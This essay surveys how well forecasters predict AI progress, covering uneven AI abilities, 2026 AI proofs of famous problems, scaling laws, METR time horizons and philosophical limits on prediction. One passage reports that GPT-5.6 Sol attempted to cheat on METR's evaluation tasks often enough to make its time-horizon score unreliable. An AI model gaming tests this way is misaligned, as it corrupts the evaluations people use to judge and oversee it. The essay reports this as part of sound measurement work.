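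The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right across repeated tries and variants of each question, the average fell to 85.8%. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less on visual questions than on text.

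The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Even on these questions, the best models were nearly always right. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress over the previous six months. The claim that AI can't do simple things is out of date, since it now does most of them, though slightly unreliably.

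Models are much further behind on some visual tasks. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported results on 85 problems that involve searching a picture closely, for example to count separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, then among the strongest models at reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. The companies behind both models have since released better ones, but in November *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, still showed consistent failures.

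*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) describes visual tests that people either solve almost perfectly or fail completely, depending on whether they have the perceptual ability being tested. Models often score in between. A forecaster who reads a score of 50% as "halfway to the human level" is mistaken, because people seldom score in the middle on these tests.

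AI systems only loosely share an order of task difficulty, so forecasters cannot simply replace the human order with a single machine one. On roughly a hundred software tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six.

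### When present ability is a poor guide

These results describe what AI can do now, and most forecasts start from there. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued against relying too much on current abilities. Erdil accepted that extending past results is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, or does very badly, Erdil thought it better to ask how hard the task is in itself.

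As evidence, Erdil cites forecasts based on the assumption that future AI would be like present AI, only better. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that a task could be automated only if a programmer could write rules covering every contingency. Within a decade, deep learning had made such rules unnecessary. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, with no entry for programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images.

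The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on economic output has the same structure. About 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models, and automating 23% of those would be profitable, so 4.6% of all tasks would be automated. Acemoglu assumed that automation saves about 30% of labour costs, and labour is half the cost of a task, so each automated task becomes 15% cheaper. In Erdil's reconstruction, that raises output by about 0.8% over ten years, close to Acemoglu's published 0.7%. Erdil calls this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but thinks it is a mistake to hold the list of tasks fixed for a decade.

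Erdil's alternative starts from the brain. A human brain shows that some learning algorithm can match human abilities with about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10²⁴ operations of "training" by the age of 30, and one lifetime of data. Developers can already supply the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, but they lack the algorithm. Evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find it, and Erdil guesses that AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far.

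If the computing power needed is equally likely to fall within any of the remaining powers of ten, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of at least 15, a chance of up to 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model. The resulting 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 is a minimum in this argument, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

I wouldn't put much weight on the 10%.

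The even spread over powers of ten is a guess, and estimates of the brain's computing power are open to the objections that Sarma and colleagues raised against Biological Anchors. The argument is more useful for predicting the order in which tasks will be automated than for predicting dates. It implies that AI should reach human level first where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people an especially efficient method. Erdil therefore expected scientific reasoning to be more exposed to automation than perception and movement, whereas an influential 2023 study of exposure to language models had treated the need for scientific skill as a sign that a task would resist automation.

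### Mathematics

That prediction was tested in mathematics within eighteen months. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), only 17 forecasters gave estimates, and their median was December 2035 for an AI to solve one independently, with the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal.

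In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, the easier question of how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Their answers for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

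A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (The Straits Times). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A few years earlier, people had mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently.

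The survey's median was about 28 years too late. The panel's forecasts are harder to grade, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen and because of how the question defined "solved". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that it meant recognised by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. He gave 2% for 2027 almost entirely for that reason. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify by then, so his forecast will probably score very well even though AI has already done the mathematics.

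Many panellists judged how hard the problems would be for AI by how hard they are for people. According to LEAP's summary of their written explanations, those with low forecasts stressed the difficulty for humans. One mathematician contrasted an Olympiad question, which a gifted teenager can solve in an afternoon, with problems that can take up entire careers. Others noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years. Those with high forecasts more often pointed out that mathematics has a clear structure and that its answers can be verified.

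Mayland gave a 40% chance of a solution by 2030, twice the panel's median, and said that if his forecast was too low, Moravec's paradox was the most likely reason. His forecast depended most on how seriously he took a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away. A rival company got there first, about 20 months after the remark. Hassabis had an interest in the outcome, but his remark turned out to be better evidence than the human record.

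Guessing from human difficulty doesn't fully explain the forecasting error. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, so forecasters could watch the scores and had less need to guess from what humans find difficult. They still underestimated progress. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual scores were 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Some of the error therefore came from underestimating the pace of progress in general. Todd had also given only a 7% chance of a Millennium-type result by December 2027, partly from expecting a larger gap between answering difficult questions and having new ideas.

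Evolution may not be the main reason AI became good at mathematics so early. A computer can check a formal proof, which gives developers a reliable training signal that is easy to obtain, and Erdil also mentions that clear criteria for success help reinforcement learning. The two explanations often lead to the same forecast, but they differ on the mug question. Its answer is as easy to check as a sum, yet models still do disproportionately badly on such questions, which favours Moravec's evolutionary explanation. Business strategy would test the opposite case, since it is recent in evolutionary terms but very slow to check. A forecaster would do well to consider both how old a skill is in evolutionary terms and how easily its results can be checked.

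AI also solved these problems differently from how humans would. Mathematicians expect someone who has proved a theorem to be able to explain it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes AI papers that are almost impenetrable to human readers. The Navier–Stokes paper came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper, though Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

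Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, objected in September that solving problems is only a proxy for conceptual understanding. Their letter, quoted in The Straits Times, was about the health of their field, but the distinction also matters for forecasting. Panellists who said that these problems required deep new concepts assumed that the proof and the understanding would arrive together, as they usually do with people, but AI produced the proofs before mathematicians could follow them.

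### Too early or too late, task by task

Neglecting AI's uneven abilities makes forecasts wrong in both directions. Forecasters have expected progress later than it came on problems that people find very hard and computers can check, and often too soon on seeing, moving and doing simple things right every time. Mitchell recounts that in 2016 Business Insider predicted 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. At the end of 2024, driverless vehicles provided an estimated 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips.

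Perception was only part of that delay. Mayland argues that AI is deployed more slowly than it is developed, because each new city brings more regulation and the cars have to be built. His forecasts double the 0.27% every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3% in 2027. If Mayland's forecast is closer, the experts will have overestimated how quickly self-driving cars would spread in the same year that they underestimated progress in mathematics.

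Forecasts of when AI will do whole jobs have also tended to be too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years. Ten years later, Mitchell reports that AI has replaced no radiologists and that there is a shortage of them. Researchers test AI on separate tasks, but a job also requires someone to fit the tasks together and cope when they change. Mitchell quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles professional work.

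The warning is a good one for radiology but applies less well to software, where programmers can test much of their work automatically. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. Reliability matters in both fields. An agent that gets each of 50 independent steps right 98% of the time finishes without a mistake only 36% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its errors. This is easier in code because failing tests reveal errors, while a radiologist may not learn of a missed tumour for months.

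Behaviour that nobody specified can make forecasts either too late or too early. Unexpected abilities make them too late, as with Ng's table, and unexpected failures make forecasts of use too early. A development process with many parts can also cause errors in both directions. Anyone who judged AI's mathematics in mid-2026 by questioning a public chatbot would have underestimated it, because the test left out the unreleased model, the thousands of agents and the 88 hours. Driverless cars were delayed because they also depended on regulators and factories.

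Forecasts of AGI combine all of these tasks into one date. If AGI has to match people at every cognitive task, it arrives only when AI has mastered the last of them, which may be something a child can do. By then AI would be far beyond people at many other things. Its effects could come sooner, because speeding up AI research depends much more on coding and mathematics than on counting objects, and faster research could also help fix the remaining weaknesses sooner. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 because models still misread pictures could be right about the date and still be badly unprepared for AI's effects in 2028.

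## What trends can and cannot predict

The people who expected AI to take decades to produce a famous proof were predicting a single event, which is often much harder than predicting an average over many such events. A life insurer can predict fairly well how many customers will die next year, but not which ones. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has about a 95% chance of falling between 40% and 60%. In 10,000 tosses, it has about the same chance of falling between 49% and 51%, though each toss is no easier to predict.

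Averaging only removes errors that are independent of one another. An insurer can't protect itself from an epidemic by signing up more customers, because the epidemic raises every customer's risk at once. If the errors on any two items have a correlation of 0.1, the error in the average never falls below about a third of the error on a single item, however many items there are. Averaging over AI tasks smooths out the oddities of each task, but it doesn't remove the effect of a chip shortage or a new training method, which affects nearly every task at the same time.

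### Scaling laws

A language model's loss is the most regular average in AI. For each stretch of text in pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers average over so many tokens that luck on particular words hardly affects the result.

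A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers train with more computing power. A common form is

L = L0 + a·C^(−b)

where C is the computing power that goes into training. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the part of the loss that more training can remove. Its size at C = 1 is a, and the exponent b determines how quickly it shrinks.

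If L0 = 1.7, a = 2 and b = 0.1, and C = 1 stands for a small test run, the test run has a loss of 3.7. A run with a thousand times the computing power has a loss of 1.7 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.7, and one with a million times has a loss of 2.2. The gains are predictable, but it takes a thousand times more computing power to halve the removable part of the loss. The probability the model typically gives the right token rises from 2.5% to 7% and then to 11%, and it could never pass 18%.

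*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows where the small exponent comes from. In the standard version of the formula, one term shrinks as the model gets more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and another as it is trained on more data. Computing power is proportional to parameters times data, so a hundredfold increase allows roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. If the two terms have exponents α and β, dividing computing power optimally between parameters and data gives the exponent b = αβ/(α + β), which is 0.1 when both are 0.2.

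The best-known success of this method is the prediction of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI's 2023 technical report describes how the team fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The team made the prediction shortly after the main training run began, without using any of its results, and the prediction was very close to the actual loss.

Scaling laws are harder to find than this success suggests. Two of the most influential studies reached different conclusions about whether to enlarge models faster than their training data, and developers who followed the earlier one gave their models too little data. Lourie and Cho's team trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. When the team tried four combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size,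 no law was visible. With 64 combinations a law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. A scaling law describes the best result a developer can get at each size, so badly tuned runs hide it.

Small errors also grow when a forecaster extends the curve a long way. In the example above, suppose b is really 0.09. The run with a million times the computing power then has a loss of 2.28 instead of 2.20. The difference is small, but on the original curve a developer could have reached 2.28 with a quarter of that computing power.

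In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its pretraining perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) had improved over time and, according to Zvi in *AI #196*, proposed using perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. The measure's usefulness would depend on how closely the loss tracks what models can do.

### From loss to particular skills

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that on many tasks small models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did far better. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the smaller models' scores, because those scores were flat.

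Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the sudden jumps in models' abilities came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, scores 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, at 90% it scores 59%, and at 98% it scores 90%. The score can therefore rise sharply even if accuracy per digit rises steadily. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked much less sudden.

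This helps forecasters who can measure the steadier underlying quantity, because they may see an ability coming before it shows up in the usual score. It matters less to someone who needs the right total on an invoice, for whom a model with 70% accuracy per digit is useless and one with 98% is nearly reliable. Some improvements also stayed sudden under other scoring rules, according to later work cited in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025).

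The same paper measured how common regular scaling is. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined the 46 tasks used in an earlier project, which had reported a simple relationship between loss and task scores. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped. The tasks came from well-known test sets, so the irregular cases were not obscure ones.

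The trends also depended on details of the set-up. A second project had used ten of the same tasks, and three of them gave visibly different trends in the two projects. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores went up and down in the project that offered fewer answer choices and followed a clean curve in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project found no trend only because its models were too similar in loss for one to show.

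The 39% figure is therefore a reason for caution about current practice more than evidence of a fixed property of language models. It comes from one set of tasks, and the BoolQ case shows that a poor experiment can hide a real trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better methods might make more tasks predictable.

When models are trained on the same data, those with the same loss turn out to have the same abilities, whatever their size or design. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in their 2026 study. It lets a developer predict that two models will be about equally capable, even without knowing what either will be able to do. The finding is less useful to outsiders, because companies keep changing their data and then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which the pretraining loss doesn't capture.

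### How METR measures time horizons

Averaging over tasks as well is one way to get back to a regular curve. METR did this when it introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. Finally it fits a curve for the chance of success, which can be written as

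P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. If β is 0.7, the 80% horizon is only a little over one hour. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that a few failures on very easy tasks can make the fitted curve too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

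A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, and the people METR timed knew as little about the project as a new hire would. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

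Forecasting with this measure means counting doublings. Going from a horizon of 1.5 hours to one of 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, since log₂(8/1.5) ≈ 2.4. That comes to about 17 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 10 months if it doubles every four.

This growth has since happened. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a horizon of one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, and two hours for o3, released in April. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. On these central estimates, the horizon took between 8 and 12 months to grow from 1.5 to 8 hours, much closer to the faster trend.

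METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. A model that solves most of the hardest tasks could be slightly or vastly better than the test can show, and METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable.

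By June 2026 the measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat more often than any public model it had evaluated. According to R&D World, the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest and highest differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

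Some critics think the measure was misleading even before it ran out of hard tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of people is small and biased. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that real research work is much messier than the test. Naam says the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

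The critics have a strong case about the level of the time horizon, but a weaker one about its growth. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October agents finished 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so their 50% horizon on this work was a few hours at most. But in March agents had finished only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they finished 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. Since they were doing better on tasks twice as long, the horizon at these success rates had more than doubled in seven months. Growth at 80% reliability may well be slower, and researchers probably changed which tasks they gave to agents over the period.

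METR has been trying to close this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A forecaster can extend the coding trend with some confidence for a year or so, but has no comparable record for work that requires judgement.

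### The speed-up since 2024

The trend also depends on the year the fit starts. METR's fit to all models since 2019 gives a doubling time of 196 days, which multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year. Starting the fit in 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days and a yearly factor of about 7, and starting it in 2024 gives 89 days and a factor of about 17.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. On METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, a tenfold increase per year. Replacing some tasks and adding others raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered an estimate for GPT-4 by 57%, which made the trend between them steeper.

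The Epoch Capabilities Index is a check on whether the speed-up comes from METR's tasks. Epoch AI built the index because individual benchmarks don't last. Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can't tell them apart. The index links many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that each model has an ability A and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the expected score is

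1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

where s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch's software finds the values of A, D and s that best fit all the scores together. If s is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one that is 10 points better scores 73%, and one that is 30 points better scores 95%. Above that level the benchmark reveals little, but a harder one can take over, as long as enough models have sat both.

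The scale has no natural unit. Epoch fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In December 2025 it reported that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The index covers many more subjects than METR's tasks, so this is good evidence that the speed-up was real. It is less good evidence that progress exactly doubled. A gain of 10 points among weak models and a gain of 10 points among strong ones are equal only by the assumptions of the formula. (METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic relied partly on the same index.)

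### How quickly forecast errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how far forecasters can trust trends in the costs of technologies such as solar panels and transistors.

They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent. If solar panels cost more than expected one year, the forecast cost for every later year rises too, whereas a model with a fixed trend line would predict that the cost returns to the line.

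When the forecaster estimates the drift from m years of past changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the variance of the error in the logarithm is roughly

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The term τ is there because new shocks pile up. The term τ²/m is there because the forecaster has misjudged the drift a little, and the mistake repeats every year. When the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, the two sources of error are equal. Beyond that, misjudging the trend matters more.

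For solar panels, K is about 0.15. With ten years of data, a forecast two years ahead has a standard error of 0.15 × √(2 + 0.4), or 0.23, which is a factor of 1.26 in cost. For a forecast ten years ahead, the standard error is 0.15 × √(10 + 10), or 0.67, a factor of 1.96. About a third of the time, the actual cost in ten years would be more than about double or less than about half the forecast.

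Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical data for 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous six years of costs. Errors grew with time in about the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. After they corrected for this, the model fitted well. With the correction, the factors in the solar example become about 1.32 at two years and 2.44 at ten.

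These results show that trend forecasts can be useful and that forecasters can know in advance roughly how wrong they will be. The results may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies with no clear record of improvement, and a forecaster can't know beforehand which technologies those will be. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was also some evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

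AI may be harder to forecast than solar panels because technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, and its K was 0.83. With ten years of data, the simple formula gives a two-year forecast for it a standard error of a factor of 3.6. Even at a doubling time of seven months, time horizons have grown faster than any cost in the sample fell. Nobody has tested whether the relationship between speed and noise also holds for AI abilities, but if it does, a two-year forecast of time horizons could easily be off by a factor of several.

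The other reason is the short record. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts kept improving as they used more past data, up to 16 years, the longest period they could test with enough technologies. A forecaster following that rule in early 2025 would have chosen METR's seven-month trend since 2019 over the faster trend since 2024, but the faster trend proved more accurate. A forecaster who suspects the trend has changed has to choose between a long record that may be out of date and a short one that may be mostly noise.

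Consulting a second trend doesn't help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how many units manufacturers had produced. When one was wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### What breaks a trend

Trends in AI depend on inputs, some of which can't keep growing at their current rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued in early 2026 that the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 had a temporary source, and so would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been using very little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows threefold, its share rises to 3%, 11% and 37%,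 and would have to exceed 100% in the fourth year. The arithmetic is sound, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026, perhaps because growth was now coming from another source.

A new method can also change a trend, and extrapolating from old data won't predict the change. Reasoning models are the clearest recent example. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. The gains came largely without larger training runs. C in the scaling law had hardly changed, so someone forecasting from computing power alone would have predicted almost no progress.

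Trends are least useful for tasks that AI can barely do. As Erdil points out, a straight line through near-zero scores can put success decades or centuries away.

The hardest break in a trend to forecast is AI speeding up its own development. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, meaning that AI would improve as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' hardly moved. The groups were tiny, but their near agreement under the same assumption about AI's abilities is striking.

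Farmer and Lafond's error bands don't cover this possibility well. Their data include several breaks in trend, which they found were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But their model assumes that the drift stays constant however advanced the technology becomes. Solar panels don't help develop better solar panels, but if better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI, the drift rises as the technology improves. The AI 2027 forecasters' errors show how hard it is to estimate the size of that increase.

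## Whether the growth of knowledge can be predicted in principle

With better measurements, forecasters might one day learn how strongly AI speeds up its own development. Some critics doubt that any measurements would be enough to predict progress. They argue that nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it, that complex systems can't be modelled in full, that unprecedented events have no past cases to learn from, or that forecasts change what they predict.

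### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called historicism, the belief that people can use scientific laws of history to predict its later stages, as Marxists predicted the end of capitalism. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who had understood in 1957 how the internet would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery.

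Popper accepted that this falls short of a proof. In 1982 he published a formal proof meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. That leaves open whether another predictor could predict them, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he extended the conclusion to whole societies.

The best reply is that someone can predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. Mayland, for instance, could give odds on AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem without having a proof. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Its main objection is that Popper made his claim true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody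 has any of it yet. A professor could similarly say that students can't answer the questions they don't know the answers to, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. There will surely be many discoveries that nobody foresaw, but we know this from experience rather than logic.

Popper also warned against confusing trends with laws. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Societies are not like this, and a trend in a society lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of Theodore Modis, who fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s. He expected use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

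This is a good reason not to treat METR's time-horizon trend as a law. But forecasters don't need a law if they know roughly how often such trends break, and Popper never denied that trends were useful. He also said that his argument allows predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani defends this reading against Popperians who reject all predictions about people, and takes the argument to cover only the overall course of history, not dated claims about particular events.

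Some believers in rapid progress have made the opposite mistake. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable, but said that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was not important. The process is important for predicting when the singularity will happen, because someone who doesn't know what the process involves can't say how long it will take.

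### Complexity

In a complex system the parts affect one another, so small differences can grow into large ones. Suppose an error in measuring the system's present state doubles every two days. A measurement a thousand times more precise then extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand.

*The AI Calculation Debate* (Sunstein, 2024) argues that neither AI nor any person could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. Sunstein attributes this to a lack of data, not randomness, because such success depends on a vast number of factors and on how people influence one another. In another of Sunstein's examples, described in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, 160 research teams used years of detailed data on families with unmarried parents to predict how the families would be doing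 the following year. Their machine-learning models did only slightly better than chance.

Sunstein writes about what AI can predict, but the same limits apply to people who forecast AI, because its development depends on how companies and governments react to one another. He allows that a powerful enough system might give an accurate range of probabilities, though some ranges will never become narrow.

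Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, draw a much stronger conclusion, that AGI is impossible. They argue that computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only in part. They conclude that no program can reproduce what the whole system does.

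Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument relies on the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players rises by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, so their money shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, the expected fortune is more than 130 times the stake, while the typical player has about half a percent of their stake left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is also non-ergodic, so a model trained on past behaviour is not guaranteed to work in future.

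Even in this gamble, a forecaster who knows the rules can work out that about 14% of players will be ahead after 100 rounds, though not which ones. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the example carries over to real complex systems, and nobody knows the odds for AI. But some complex systems do have stable statistics. July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Landgrebe and Smith give human language as an example of complexity, yet scaling laws for language models are regular enough that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss.

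The claim that AGI will never exist is also a forecast, and a bolder one than most predicted dates for its arrival. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that the behaviour found in human dialogue could not be modelled mathematically, so no program could implement such a model and AGI was impossible. ChatGPT appeared three years later. They now accept language models as partial models of complex systems and attribute high benchmark scores largely to test material in the training data. Such material can't explain the proofs of 2026, since nobody had proved those theorems before. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is not a complex system in their sense. But then AI could transform research without counting as AGI, and their argument would matter much less to anyone preparing for AI's effects.

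They present the impossibility as mathematical, so they might object to calling it a forecast. But one of their premises is that scientists will not obtain adequate models of complex systems. That is a prediction about future knowledge, the kind Popper thought nobody could make. They also assume that a machine has to reproduce the whole human system to match its abilities, but chess programs matched human players without doing so.

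### Events without a precedent

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to probabilities that lack any basis a sceptic would have to accept. They focus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction and consider three possible grounds for it.

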